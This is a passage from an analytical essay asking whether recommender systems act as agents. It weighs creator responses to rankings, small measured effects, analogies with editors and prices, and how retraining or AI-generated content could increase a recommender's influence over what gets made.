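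Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, because creators can't easily take their followers with them. Moving also helps less if the other platforms reward the same things. Hardt and colleagues show how this can happen in a market with many small platforms that share the same goal. Each platform has almost no power alone, so it adapts to the content it finds, but that content is a response to the ranking they all use. Creators in such a market could face strong pressure to make short videos, even though no single platform could reduce that pressure.

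Creators who refuse to adapt may also lose their audience to others who will, if there are enough of them. But Nettle's singers show that people's habits can outweigh the reward. Creators' aims therefore limit a recommender's reach, and may sometimes determine the direction of change.

### Are the responses too small to matter?

In the experiment on small video creators, doubling exposure raised uploads by only about 3%. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.2 between how much a large short-video platform showed a topic and how much creators made about it, across hundreds of topics. The paper treats this as evidence that the platform can influence creators. But the correlation accounts for only 4% of the variation, and part of the correlation may exist because a platform has more videos to show on topics that creators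 already like.

Defenders of the wide view can reply that these figures measure how much creators make, and that a small change in what they make could still add up. In the breeder illustration, a fidelity of 0.03 would move the average post as far in 60 rounds as a fidelity of 0.3 would in six. If a round takes four months, about as long as French newspapers took to make more video, 60 rounds would take 20 years and six would take two.

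Platforms change their rankings far too often to reward one trait consistently for 20 years. If creators also drifted a fifth of the way back in each round, the average post would never move more than about 0.26 standard deviations. So this objection could make the wide view unimportant in practice, though it doesn't refute it. It depends more than the other three objections on measurements nobody has made.

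### Editors, markets and prices

A magazine editor who buys only crime stories will soon receive more of them, and farmers plant more wheat when its price rises. Prices change what people produce even though they can't plan as an editor can, so a recommender's influence on what creators make isn't enough to make it an agent.

Reach alone doesn't make something an agent, and in this respect a recommender that only predicts clicks is more like a price than an editor. But a price in a competitive market results from the decisions of many buyers and sellers, while one company sets a platform's ranking and can change it overnight. According to *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a forecast with no competitors influences events more than one of several competing forecasts does. A ranking can also treat each person differently, which increases performative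 power in Hardt and colleagues' model.

Exposure rewards creators somewhat like money does, which is why the platform in Chen and colleagues' model can replace some of it with cash. But exposure uses up viewers' time, so rewarding creators with exposure also changes what viewers see.

The most important difference between a recommender and a market price, such as the price of wheat, is that a company can retrain the recommender. A system that used to predict the next click can learn from engagement over a year instead, while its list of possible actions stays the same. Training would then reward the system for using the influence it already had on creators.

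### Selecting, generating and acting

A system that only selects among existing items may have more influence than one that generates content or takes actions, if creators respond to what it selects. A recommender on a live platform, for example, may affect what people read next year more than a text generator whose output only a few people ever see. Selection has less reach when the options can't respond. A search engine for an archive of nineteenth-century newspapers can hide or promote old articles, but its rankings can't change what those newspapers published.

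Judging a selector's reach, and whether it might exploit that reach, takes information beyond the list of items it can choose today. Its reach depends on who supplies its options, how quickly they respond and whether their responses build up. Whether it might exploit that reach depends on what its developers reward, over what period, and whether they compare versions in separate markets.

Selecting is still slower and less precise than generating. A generator can produce a specific item immediately, but a selector has to wait for other people to make something close to what it rewards, and they may refuse, misunderstand or leave. The delay also gives outsiders more time to notice what is happening.

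Cheap AI content weakens that protection, because AI creators can respond within hours and have no aims except those people give them. In El and Zou's experiment, the simulated readers only chose between existing posts, but their choices changed what the language models wrote next. If a platform used its rankings to train a content generator in the same way, its recommender would still only select existing items, but its selections would change what the generator produced.
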